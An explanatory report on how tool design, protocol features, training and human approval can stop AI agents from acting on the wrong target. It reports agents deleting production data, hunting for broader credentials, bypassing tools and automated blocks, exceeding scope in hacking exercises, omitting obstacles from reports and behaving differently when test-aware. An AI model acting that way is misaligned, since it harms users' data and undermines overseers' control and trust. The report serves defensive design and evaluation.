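The pause is even less likely to help AI agents. A 2.5-second delay gives a doctor time to look at the screen, but a language model computes nothing while it waits. Writing down the target might help more, because the model's next step is then based partly on those words. The evidence for this is limited and mixed. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, written previews clearly helped only one of three models.

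Doctors and agents also made errors for different reasons. Re-entry worked in hospitals where most wrong-patient orders followed an interruption and the doctor already knew the right patient. In Babu and Indukuri's test, many of the agents' errors came from choosing the wrong meeting. An agent that has chosen the wrong meeting will enter that meeting's name, and the tool's check will pass.

On the other hand, agents avoid the main drawback, which is the time the step takes. Three hours of clinicians' time is a lot to spend preventing one wrong order, particularly when the clinician would have caught many of those errors within minutes anyway. An agent only has to write a few extra words. Researchers could also repeat Adelman's trial on agents fairly easily, by randomly assigning the same tasks to no check, a yes-or-no confirmation, or a field for the target. They could set the right target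 in advance and count every action that missed it, instead of inferring errors from cancelled orders.

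## How can tools refuse to act until the target is named?

Engineers who run large computer systems use habits such as typing full names and previewing deletions to avoid acting on the wrong target. A tool built for agents can turn these habits into rules by rejecting any call that omits the target or describes it wrongly. Two outages at software companies, neither involving AI, show which mistakes such rules would catch and why requiring an identifier is not enough.

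### The wrong server and the wrong identifiers

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, deleted data from the company's main database while trying to repair its spare copy. The main database was on a server named `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` and the copy was on `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the copy had fallen behind during a spike in load, and rebuilding it meant first emptying its data directory. The copying program then hung without a useful message. Late that evening, the engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to empty the directory again, but ran the command on `db1` instead of `db2`. By the time the engineer stopped it, a second or two after noticing the mistake, it had removed around 300 GB.

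This was a mode error, since the same command empties the directory on either server. GitLab responded by changing the command prompt, the text at the start of each line in a terminal, to show more clearly which server and environment an engineer was using. It chose not to block dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer delete command would protect against only one of the many ways to lose data.

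A clearer shell prompt may not help an agent, because many tools return only a command's output. The equivalent for an agent is a tool call that requires the server's full name. With that requirement, the engineer, who meant to work on the spare copy, would presumably have written `db2`.

Atlassian, which sells workplace software such as Jira, had an outage in April 2022 even though its deletion script identified every target explicitly. The company wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites, where a site holds all the products a customer uses. Atlassian (2022) explains in its review that the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app on each site. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whichever app or site the identifier referred to. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites, representing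 775 customers.

None of Atlassian's usual precautions caught the mistake. Peer reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. Testing in staging could not reveal the problem because the identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites worked because its list was made before the misunderstanding and contained the right app identifiers. According to an earlier Atlassian statement quoted by TechRadar (2022), the script also ran in the wrong mode, deleting data permanently instead of marking it for later deletion.

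The call left out what kind of thing each identifier referred to. If it had included `kind="app"`, software could have looked up the first identifier, found that it referred to a site, and stopped.

### From habits to rules

A tool that requires full names has no default target. If a call omits the cluster, the tool returns an error instead of using the current context. The tool should also take the whole name in one call. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, a proposal that became part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Alexander (2026) prefers `create_context(cluster="staging")` to creating a context first and choosing its cluster afterwards. A single call never leaves a half-configured context that another command could use.

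Even a full name can later refer to a different target. If someone deletes the `orders` namespace and creates another with the same name, an old instruction to delete `orders` now applies to the new one. An identifier that the system never reuses avoids this, because the old identifier stops working. When GitLab restored its database, it added 100,000 to the counters that number new records, so that no new record would get a number that a lost one might have had.

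An identifier can also include a prefix for the type of thing it identifies. In Alexander's example, a shopping basket has the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, so software could reject it where a customer's or an invoice's identifier is required. Similar prefixes for sites and apps could have stopped Atlassian's script before it looked anything up. Alexander advises against including more than the type, such as a user's number and a date, because a model may then guess identifiers instead of looking them up. For the same reason, a volume's environment should go in a separate argument.

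A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. CLI Agent Spec's *Side Effects & Destructive Operations*, a guide to command-line tools for agents, gives the example of a dry run for deleting user 42, which reports that the user is Alice, that 234 related records would be affected, and that the deletion is irreversible. An agent or a reviewer who expected a test account with no records would have good reason to stop. A dry run of Atlassian's script could have reported that its targets were 883 sites, when everyone expected them to be apps.

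Some services make people type a resource's name before deleting it, as GitHub does for code repositories. Like re-entering a patient's initials, this makes a person look at the name. It doesn't help an agent in the same way, so software has to check the name against a source other than the one the agent copied it from. A general flag such as `--confirm-destructive` is even weaker because it doesn't name anything. CLI Agent Spec suggests that the agent's harness supply such flags automatically, but a flag that appears on every call doesn't help tell a careful deletion from a mistaken one.

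Finally, engineers can issue a separate credential for each environment. The server then refuses a staging credential on production, whatever the call says.

### A volume-deletion tool in three versions

The PocketOS deletion is a useful test for these rules. Version one of the tool works as Railway's interface did at the time:

```
delete_volume(volume_id)
```

The agent supplies a valid ID, and the tool deletes the production volume. Abdelwahab describes this as the interface's normal contract, in which an authenticated caller requests an operation and it runs.

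Version two also requires the environment:

```
delete_volume(volume_id, environment)
```

Before deleting anything, the tool looks up which environments the volume serves. Write $E(v)$ for that set and $s$ for the environment that the agent stated. The deletion goes ahead only if

$$E(v) = \{s\}.$$

Requiring only that $s$ be in $E(v)$ would be a mistake. It remains unclear whether the PocketOS volume served both production and staging. If it did, the looser rule would allow the deletion when the agent writes "staging". The strict rule would refuse that answer whether or not the volume served both. Unlike Babu and Indukuri's confidence gate, version two can stop an agent that is sure of the wrong answer.

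Version two does not tie the deletion to anything that the agent or a person inspected beforehand. Someone might preview one volume and then delete another in the same environment, or the volume might change after the preview. Version three therefore splits the deletion into two calls:

```
plan_deletion(volume_id, environment)
delete_volume(token)
```

The planning call makes the same comparison as version two. If the environment matches, the call returns a dry run listing the volume's name, its environment and the services that use it. It also returns a one-time token that works only for that volume in that state. When the agent sends the token back, the tool looks up the same facts again and refuses to act if any have changed.

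Suppose an agent previews a staging volume at 14:00 and finds that no service uses it. At 14:03, a colleague attaches it to a staging service and starts saving measurements there. At 14:05, version two would still find that the volume belongs to staging and delete it. Version three would find a service that was not in the preview and refuse. The tool must also lock the volume during the final lookup and deletion so that nothing can change between them.

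UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* apply the same idea to human approval. Each approval covers one exact effect on one exact state, lasts 15 minutes and works once. If anything relevant changes, the program must prepare a new request instead of reusing the old approval.

The designer has to choose which facts the token covers. A busy database changes size constantly, so a token tied to the exact size would almost always fail. Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies*, a guide to building MCP tools in Python, warns of a similar problem with questions to the user. If a question includes a timestamp that changes on each attempt, the server treats every recorded answer as out of date and repeats the question. For a volume, the token should cover facts that could change the decision, such as the volume's environment and the services that use it.

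Version three stops the PocketOS deletion at the planning call, which finds the mismatch and issues no token. It might not have helped another Railway customer, who lost production data eleven days earlier. In the forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer explains that a database service had two volumes attached at the same location, which stopped it from starting. The customer used the same Railway operation to delete one of them, and deleted the one with the production data. Both volumes belonged to the same service, so naming the environment would not have told them apart. A preview showing, for example, when each volume last received data might have done so if someone had read it.

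| What goes wrong | Version one | Version two | Version three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes "staging" for a production volume, as it probably would have at PocketOS | Deletes | Refuses | Refuses to issue a token |
| A colleague starts using a spare staging volume after the preview | Deletes | Deletes | Refuses |
| A service has two volumes and the agent picks the wrong one | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes unless someone spots the error in the preview |
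| The agent looks up a wrong volume and copies its environment into the call | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes unless someone spots the error in the preview |

A token proves that a dry run took place, but not that anyone considered the result. Agent First CLI's *Signal Danger*, another guide for people who write command-line tools, acknowledges that an agent can pass the token along without reasoning about the danger. It recommends that a separate policy or a person inspect the result before the token is passed along.

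### Why the two descriptions need different sources

How many wrong IDs version two catches depends on where the agent gets the environment's name. Let $A$ be the event that the ID belongs to the wrong volume, and $B$ the event that the stated environment matches the volume with that ID. The check misses an error when both happen:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

The last term is the chance that the name matches, given that the ID is wrong. It can be anywhere from almost zero to one.

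In a made-up example, agents attempt 10,000 deletions, all meant for staging volumes, but 200 of them (2%) use the ID of a production volume. If the agents take the environment from the user's request, they write "production" by mistake 1% of the time, whether or not the ID is right, so the check misses two of the 200 errors. If they instead look up the volume by its ID and copy the environment from the result, the name always matches and the check misses all 200.

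| Source of the environment's name | Wrong deletions allowed | Correct deletions refused |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 2 | 98 |
| The request half the time, the volume's record half the time | 101 | 49 |
| The volume's record | 200 | 0 |

A check never refuses anything if every name it receives comes from the volume's record. Someone watching only the number of refusals could easily conclude that the agents had stopped making mistakes.

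MCP uses this kind of comparison for a different purpose. A developer can have the client, the program that connects the model to its tools, copy an argument such as a database's region into the header of a request. Network equipment can then read the region without reading the rest of the request. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the server must reject a request whose header and body don't match, so that nobody can get approval for one operation and run another. But the client copies the header value from the body, so if the agent chose the wrong region, both are wrong and the request passes the check.

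A refusal can also give the agent the answer it needs to pass the check. *Tools* (2026), the section of the Model Context Protocol specification on tool calls, recommends returning a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. This is sensible for a badly formatted date, but if the error is "this volume is in production, not staging", an agent still trying to finish its task can write "production" and repeat the call. The tool could leave the right environment out of its error, but the agent might look it up. A safer design would block further attempts on that volume until a person intervenes.

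The second description can also come from somewhere other than the model. The Python guide shows how a function can fill in an argument from the server's own records. The model never sees the argument, and the software ignores any value the client sends for it. A company that starts an agent on a staging task could record "staging" in the task's settings and have the deletion tool read it from there. The agent must not be able to edit that setting. The person who starts the task may still choose the wrong environment, but that mistake has no particular connection to the agent choosing the wrong ID.

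### What the Model Context Protocol provides

The MCP specification released on 28 July 2026 includes most of the features needed to build a tool like version three, but using them is optional for developers.

**Required arguments.** Each tool has a schema that can mark arguments as required, and servers must validate what they receive. One example in the specification requires a region along with a database query. But the specification doesn't require a deletion tool to have an argument for its target, so a tool that takes no arguments and deletes whatever is currently selected would also comply.

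**Labels for destructive tools.** A developer can use a label named `destructiveHint` to indicate whether a tool may destroy something. If the label is missing, clients should assume that it may. Many servers omit the label, and clients differ in how strictly they follow this cautious default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can also supply false labels, so clients must not rely on labels from servers they don't trust.

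Even an accurate label describes the tool, not the particular call, so it is the same whether the target is an empty test volume or a company's only database. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes letting a client send the intended arguments before making a call and receive information specific to them, which could show that the call affects production. The proposal is still a draft, and Model Context Protocol lists labels that change from call to call as an open question.

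**Requests for missing input.** A server can return `input_required` and a question instead of carrying out a call. The client asks the user the question and sends the call again with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how the server can attach a block of data, `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged. The token in version three would fit naturally in this block.

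Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, shows why a server cannot trust the data a client returns without checking it. In his example, a server sends the prompt "Delete 3 files?" and stores the file names in the data it passes to the client. Without protection, a malicious client can replace those names with a system file and mark the confirmation step as finished. The specification therefore requires servers to detect tampering when the data affects what they do. It also recommends tying the data to the user, a short time limit and a digest of the request's main arguments (a short code that changes if the arguments do). If the data must work only once, the server has to enforce that itself.

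These measures detect changes to the request but can miss changes to the target. If a colleague starts using the spare volume, its ID and the digest stay the same. To detect this, the developer has to include facts about the volume in the digest as well. The wording of the question also matters. "Delete 3 files?" gives a number but no names, so a user could agree while thinking of three other files.

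Some clients cannot ask the user anything. Körbächer recommends that a destructive tool refuse to run in that case.

**Session state.** Earlier versions of MCP let a server store information for the length of a session, such as which database the agent had selected. But the length of a session varied by client. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept the same session from launch until the user closed the program. A selection made in one conversation could therefore still apply in the next.

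The new version has no sessions. A server that needs to remember something gives the model an identifier, called a handle, and the model includes it in later calls. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this works better than hidden state because the model can see the handle. Alexander concedes that a model might still get a handle slightly wrong, or lose it when software shortens a long conversation. If handles are long and random, a slightly wrong one will usually produce an error.

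Some hidden settings can remain after sessions are removed. A Kubernetes connector can still read the current context from the user's configuration file. A server running on the user's computer can keep a selection in memory for as long as it runs, although Alexander advises against this.

### Broken scripts, bulk jobs and ways around the tool

For a single deletion, these rules add little more than a few words and perhaps a second call. Körbächer notes that each question to the user adds another request, which sends all the original arguments again. Resending them is trivial for a volume ID but not for a call that includes a large file.

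Existing scripts are a bigger problem. If Railway made the environment a required argument, every script that deletes volumes by ID alone would stop working. Railway also couldn't easily apply the rule only to agents. Abdelwahab points out that the PocketOS agent used an ordinary token and got the same response an automated deployment script would have. Railway instead delayed permanent deletion, which let old scripts keep sending the same request.

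A survey of existing code can show how much a stricter interface would break. Before MCP dropped sessions, an automated review of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP repositories found that 90.0% did not use the session identifier in their own code. Only 2.5% used it to store application data. Alexander considered most of the necessary changes simple, but programs that started a separate server for each session needed a new design.

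A person cannot usefully inspect every target in a bulk job. A preview of Atlassian's deletion would have listed 883 entries, and a reviewer would probably have skimmed it. But software can check the type of every identifier, and a person can easily read a one-line count of sites and apps. A token could also cover one exact list, so a successful run on 30 sites would not authorise a different list of 883. If Atlassian had drawn its first 30 identifiers from the faulty list, it would have lost at most 30 sites before someone could notice.

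Agents can also bypass a tool. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already had safer ways to make changes, but the PocketOS agent skipped them by calling an old interface directly. An agent that can run shell commands can often do this by sending the same web request the tool would have sent. The check therefore needs to be in the service that performs the deletion, because every deletion request has to reach it.

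An agent can easily miss a confirmation step without trying to avoid it. In July 2026, Prisma used its own connection to erase a live database hosted by Supabase. Supabase has since welcomed the new MCP version because Supabase's MCP tools can now ask the user before running a query that would delete data. That question would not have appeared in the July incident, because Prisma's connection did not go through those tools.

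### Narrower credentials and recoverable deletion

A credential that works only in staging protects production whatever the agent says or believes. It even stops an agent that deliberately targets production and names it correctly, which version two would allow. But it can't stop an agent from choosing the wrong one of two volumes in staging, which a good dry run might catch.

A narrower credential helps only if the agent cannot find a broader one. Giving the PocketOS agent a staging token would not have been enough while it could still reach the broader one.

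*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for checking permission at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. Each check would test whether the user's task justifies that particular action on that particular object. This is stricter than checking whether the credential works in staging, but someone has to specify what the task covers. If the user only said "clean up the old volumes", the agent's choice of target may be the only specification available.

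Recoverable (soft) deletion hides data or schedules it for removal but keeps it for a while. It works regardless of why the target was wrong, so it covers both the customer who chose between two volumes and the agent that copied "production" from a record. After its outage, Atlassian committed to soft deletion across all its systems. In a November 2022 update, it reported that it had also reduced the number of services that could delete sites.

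Someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and the restoration has to work. GitLab's nightly backups had been failing because of a version mismatch, and its mail system had rejected the warnings. The engineers learned this only when they looked for the backups and found none. They restored from a copy that a colleague had happened to make about six hours before the deletion. GitLab still lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

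Atlassian's backups worked much better, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But the company had no quick way to restore hundreds of sites at once, and some customers waited up to 14 days. The deletion had also removed contact details that Atlassian needed to reach customers. A target check that stopped the script would have prevented both the data loss and the wait.

Soft deletion can cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user named meirelon describes deleting volumes that stayed in the list for the 48 hours before permanent removal. The user thought the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful command. A response such as "scheduled for permanent deletion on Friday" would make that mistake less likely.

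Companies also need a way to delete data permanently, for example to comply with privacy law. If an agent can use that option, the recovery period won't protect data it permanently deletes by mistake, so the tool should check the choice of permanent deletion as well as the target.

Both limits are much weaker for email. One credential usually lets an agent write to anyone, and the sender cannot reliably recall a message once it has left the company. A short delay before sending helps only if someone notices the wrong address in time. Checking the address against the directory entry for the person the user named would catch some of these errors before the message leaves.

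## Can agents be trained to state and check their targets?

OpenAI trains its models to be careful with consequential actions. In its workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, caused far fewer unauthorised outcomes than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tests count harmful outcomes, so they don't show whether the model has learned to identify its target, to ask about it, or just to stop more often.

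### Three habits and their rewards

Training could teach an agent three separate habits: writing the target down, looking it up just before acting, and asking the user when several candidates remain. Developers would probably use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what the developer intended.

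A grader should give an agent credit for stating its target only if the statement singles out one target, the action then affects that target, and the user meant that target. If any sentence about the target earned credit, the easiest way to earn it would be boilerplate such as "I have verified the target and will now proceed", which fits any command. Requiring the sentence to be true wouldn't help much, because "I will delete the `orders` namespace" is true on both the test cluster and production. Without the third condition, an agent could delete the wrong namespace, name it accurately and get full marks. A grader can check what the user meant in training, because whoever wrote the task chose the right target in advance, but in real use no system has that information.

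Rewarding an agent for each lookup leads to needless lookups. The agent can check the current cluster before every command, even when it is only reading a file, and then ignore the answer. It is better to reward only the outcome and build tasks in which the agent's memory is sometimes wrong. For example, every session could start on the test cluster, and in a third of them a simulated colleague could switch the session to production shortly before the deletion. An agent that relied on its earlier lookup would then delete the wrong namespace in a third of the tasks. If the switch happened in only one task in a thousand, skipping the lookup would barely reduce the agent's average reward, so the agent would probably learn to skip it.

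Rewarding questions leads to constant questions, while rewarding only finished tasks leads to guessing. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, measure the value of an agent's way of asking as the usefulness of its later actions minus the cost of its questions. A simple version of this idea shows when a question is worth asking. Give the agent 1 point for acting on the right target, deduct $L$ points for acting on a wrong one, and charge $c$ points for a question. Assume that the answer always settles the matter. If the agent's best guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, it can expect $1 - p(1+L)$ points from acting and $1 - c$ from asking. Asking is better when

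$$p > \frac{c}{1+L}.$$

If an agent loses 0.2 points for asking a question and 10 for making a mistake, it should ask when the chance of error is above 1.8%. If it loses only half a point for a mistake, it should ask when the chance is above 13%. If there is no penalty for asking, it should ask whenever it has any doubt. The penalty $L$ therefore has to vary with the damage a mistake would do. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested had not learned this, since higher stakes barely changed how often they acted.

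### What OpenAI trains and tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a test of accidental destruction. The model has to finish a task without overwriting user changes and data that the testers placed in its workspace. OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without them. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. Training seems to have replaced the prompts with little drop in scores.

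OpenAI also found that, despite this training, GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it rarely did so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test in workplace applications such as email, messaging and sales software. The testers made the instructions ambiguous and included similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish every task. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy. The policy consists of written instructions on when to get the user's approval, such as before certain messages and purchases. The testers ran each model with and without the policy.

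| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

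None of these categories counts wrong-target actions separately. Paying the wrong supplier would presumably count as an unauthorised transaction, but so would paying the right supplier without approval. Some of the errors were probably wrong-target actions, because the test included similar-looking resources. Astra took no destructive actions, which is encouraging, but even Sol took few, so the test may have given models little reason to delete things.

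The figures also leave out how many tasks the models finished. An agent that stopped whenever it had any doubt would score very well on this table. Babu and Indukuri's confidence gate would have too, even though it completed less than a third of its tasks.

To estimate behaviour in real work, OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. An automated monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and flagged 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, as the PocketOS agent had done.

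Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

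OpenAI released Astra's successor in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Such omissions would make stated targets less trustworthy. If an agent gets an error when looking up the current cluster and then writes "deleting `orders` on the test cluster" without mentioning the error, the reader has no reason to doubt the stated target.

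### Learning what to ask

When the contacts include two people named Alex, the agent can see what it needs to ask, but it is harder to ask about a preference that hasn't come up yet. Wu and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had preferences they didn't volunteer, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helped a user with everyday tasks and could ask any questions. Later, with the user offline, it was given tasks in which the right action depended on one of those preferences. Of the 284 preferences, 124 determined which object's ID belonged in a tool call, so a wrong assumption about one of them could easily lead the agent to act on the wrong target.

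Across eight models, giving an agent the relevant preference raised its accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points. Prompts that encouraged the agent to ask achieved at most 15.5% of this gain, even though some of them specified when to ask and left the agent to choose only the question. Wu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty was obtaining the preferences, not applying them.

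The size of the gap is partly due to the study's design. Wu and colleagues kept a later task only if a test agent usually succeeded when it knew the preference and failed when it didn't. For about 28% of the preferences, none of the earlier tasks called for the kind of action the preference affected, so the agent had little reason to ask about them. The weak effect of prompting is more useful, because it suggests that telling an agent to ask does not teach it what to ask.

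Wu and colleagues' measures would also help a developer reward good questions. The three measures are how often an agent asks, what share of its questions uncover a real preference, and what share of all the preferences it uncovers. An agent that asks 20 vague questions scores well only on the first. Rewarding only the share of useful questions would favour an agent that asked one safe question and then stopped. The reward should therefore also depend on how many preferences the agent uncovers.

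*GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) treats a question to the user as an action with a result, such as identifying a missing recipient. Its system is a filter outside the model. If a request such as "take care of this email" could mean archiving, deleting or replying, the filter hides the model's other tools so that it can only ask the user. The task continues once the user answers.

In a test with 120 tasks and seven models, agents pursued the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs when the system always took the most likely interpretation. With the filter, they did so in 2.5%, and task success rose from 80.1% to 97.0%. Most of the errors concerned which action to take rather than its target, and the tasks were artificial. By contrast, Babu and Indukuri's experiment with their gate counted a question as an unfinished task, so asking could only lower the success rate. Training that ended the attempt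 at each question would also penalize asking, and would teach agents to guess. Training should instead include a simulated user who answers, so that the agent can finish the task.

### Naming the right thing and acting on another

A model might name its target correctly and still act on something else. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026), a study of robot control, seems to support this worry. It gave two models the same simulated tabletop scenes and instructions, such as "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl." Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, identified the right object in 575 of 600 cases. Octo-small-1.5, a model that turns scenes and instructions into robot movements, moved towards the wrong object in 36.7% of those 575 cases.

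Jin and colleagues measured this with angles. Write $v$ for the direction of the movement, $d_t$ for the direction from the robot's hand to the right object, and $d_w$ for the direction to a competing one. They counted a movement as wrong if

$$\cos(v, d_w) - \cos(v, d_t) > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed margin. By this measure, 59.7% of the movements were towards the right object and 3.7% were unclear.

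Qwen named the objects and Octo, a separate model, made the movements, so the 36.7% doesn't show how often a single model names one thing and acts on another. The objects were also often in similar directions. In the 44 cases where the directions differed by more than 45 degrees, only 15.9% of the movements were towards the wrong object. A language-model agent has an easier job in one respect, since it can copy a cluster's name from its own statement into the command, whereas Octo had to turn words and an image into a movement.

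The researchers' method applies to language models better than their numerical result does. They kept the scene fixed, changed the object named in the instruction, and checked whether the robot's movement changed too. A case passed if this change was larger than 95% of the changes caused by rewording an instruction. OpenVLA, another robot-control model, passed in only 6.8% of cases. About 5% would have passed if naming a different object had no more effect than rewording. Octo passed in 42.7%.

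A researcher could run a similar test on a language-model agent. After the agent writes "I will delete `orders` on the test cluster", the researcher would change "test" to "production" and let the agent continue. If the next command targets production, the statement influences the action. If the command still targets the test cluster, the model is choosing the target on other grounds.

The evidence on language models is less direct, and the results for written previews were mixed. In tests reported by OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In a subset of runs likely to provoke violations, Astra always reasoned about what was in scope, but it often went on to attack targets outside the exercise. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after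 receiving only automated messages.

Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether the model would act this way against real systems. But requiring it to name the target would probably not have prevented these attacks, since it was already considering scope.

As models improve, their written statements may also become a weaker guide to their actions. OpenAI found that Astra could complete many more kinds of task without written reasoning than earlier models could, and that it had more control over what its reasoning contained. A model that can choose an action without writing out its reasoning depends less on what it writes. Naming the target in the tool call avoids this problem because the software acts on that name, regardless of how the model reasoned.

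Noticing a problem also doesn't help unless the agent stops. Jin and colleagues tested a checker on robot instructions that were blank, impossible or prohibited. When the checker only detected these instructions, OpenVLA still carried on much as before in 92.7% of cases. When the checker could also block movements, this fell to 2.8%, and 94.0% of normal commands still went through. An agent could fail similarly by looking up the cluster, writing "production", and deleting the namespace anyway. Developers who train agents to look up their targets should therefore also reward them for stopping when the target is the wrong one.

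### Written rules or training?

The PocketOS agent wrote that it had broken its written rule against guessing. Its rule about git did not literally cover the web request that deleted the volume. A written rule works only if its author foresees the situation and the model follows the rule.

Written instructions can still make a large difference. The confirmation policy cut Sol's misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. The UK AI Security Institute found a larger effect. Astra showed the out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the description of the hacking exercise did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the description ruled out internet access more explicitly.

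Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, at 3.4% against 8.0%. Adding the policy to Astra lowered its rate by only 0.4 percentage points. This comparison favours training, but Astra is also a more capable model, and OpenAI changed the data and grading it used in training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on consequential actions.

Instructions are easier to change than a model. OpenAI says that putting a confirmation policy in the prompt lets it respond quickly to a new problem and lets developers adapt the rules to their own products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the new models' tendency to leave out obstacles. For confirmations, OpenAI combines training and instructions by training the model to follow a confirmation policy and putting the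 policy in the prompt.

A trained habit of looking up the target can also prevent mistakes with tools that nobody has redesigned, whereas a rule built into one tool covers only that tool. At PocketOS, an agent with this habit could have queried the volume's environments before deleting it. The habit could also help on a website with only a "Delete" button, or with an old script whose author has left the company.

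Training only works if the habit carries over to situations it didn't cover. OpenAI has some evidence of this from two tests it built after Astra's training was complete. In one, the model ran into a barrier during office work, such as an access error or a content-policy restriction. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, an automatic reviewer had just blocked one of the model's actions in a work task. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

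Neither test involved choosing a target, but both matter for target checks. A tool that refuses to delete a production volume gives little protection if the agent then sends the request another way. Training an agent to accept a refusal therefore makes the tool's check more effective.

The 19% also shows why a trained habit can't replace such a check. A trained model does the right thing only most of the time, but a tool that compares the stated environment with the volume's record blocks every mismatch that reaches it. If Astra drew serious flags at the same rate in wider use as in the replayed coding tasks, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

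Training may be most useful for getting agents to state the target when a tool makes doing so optional. For example, an agent that always included kubectl's `--context` flag would no longer depend on the stored context, with no change to Kubernetes.

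## Does naming the target help the person who approves?

Naming the target probably helps people who read the approval prompt, but many people don't read it. In one small experiment, people approved fewer harmful actions when the prompt included the exact details of the action, though the difference could be due to chance. Automated checkers, rather than people, now review many actions. Naming the target helps these checkers only if they can look it up and determine whether the user allows it.

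### How often people say yes

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly careful user would approve those 97%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, but Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it stopped 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a synthetic test.

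Anthropic suspects that many users approve command prompts by reflex, and the higher rejection rate for plans fits this. But plans are also easier to judge, because they are mostly in ordinary language and the user can compare them with what they wanted. A command may arrive in the middle of other work and require technical knowledge. Users also normally reject a plan to ask for a different approach, so some of the 39% probably reflects preferences rather than errors caught. A plan also may not identify the target, so a user who approves "remove the old staging data" has not approved deleting any particular volume.

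Many users skip some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control.

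Some users get a prompt but can't tell from it what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever that script contains to run.

### One dangerous command among many

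Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare people with its automated check. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

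Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

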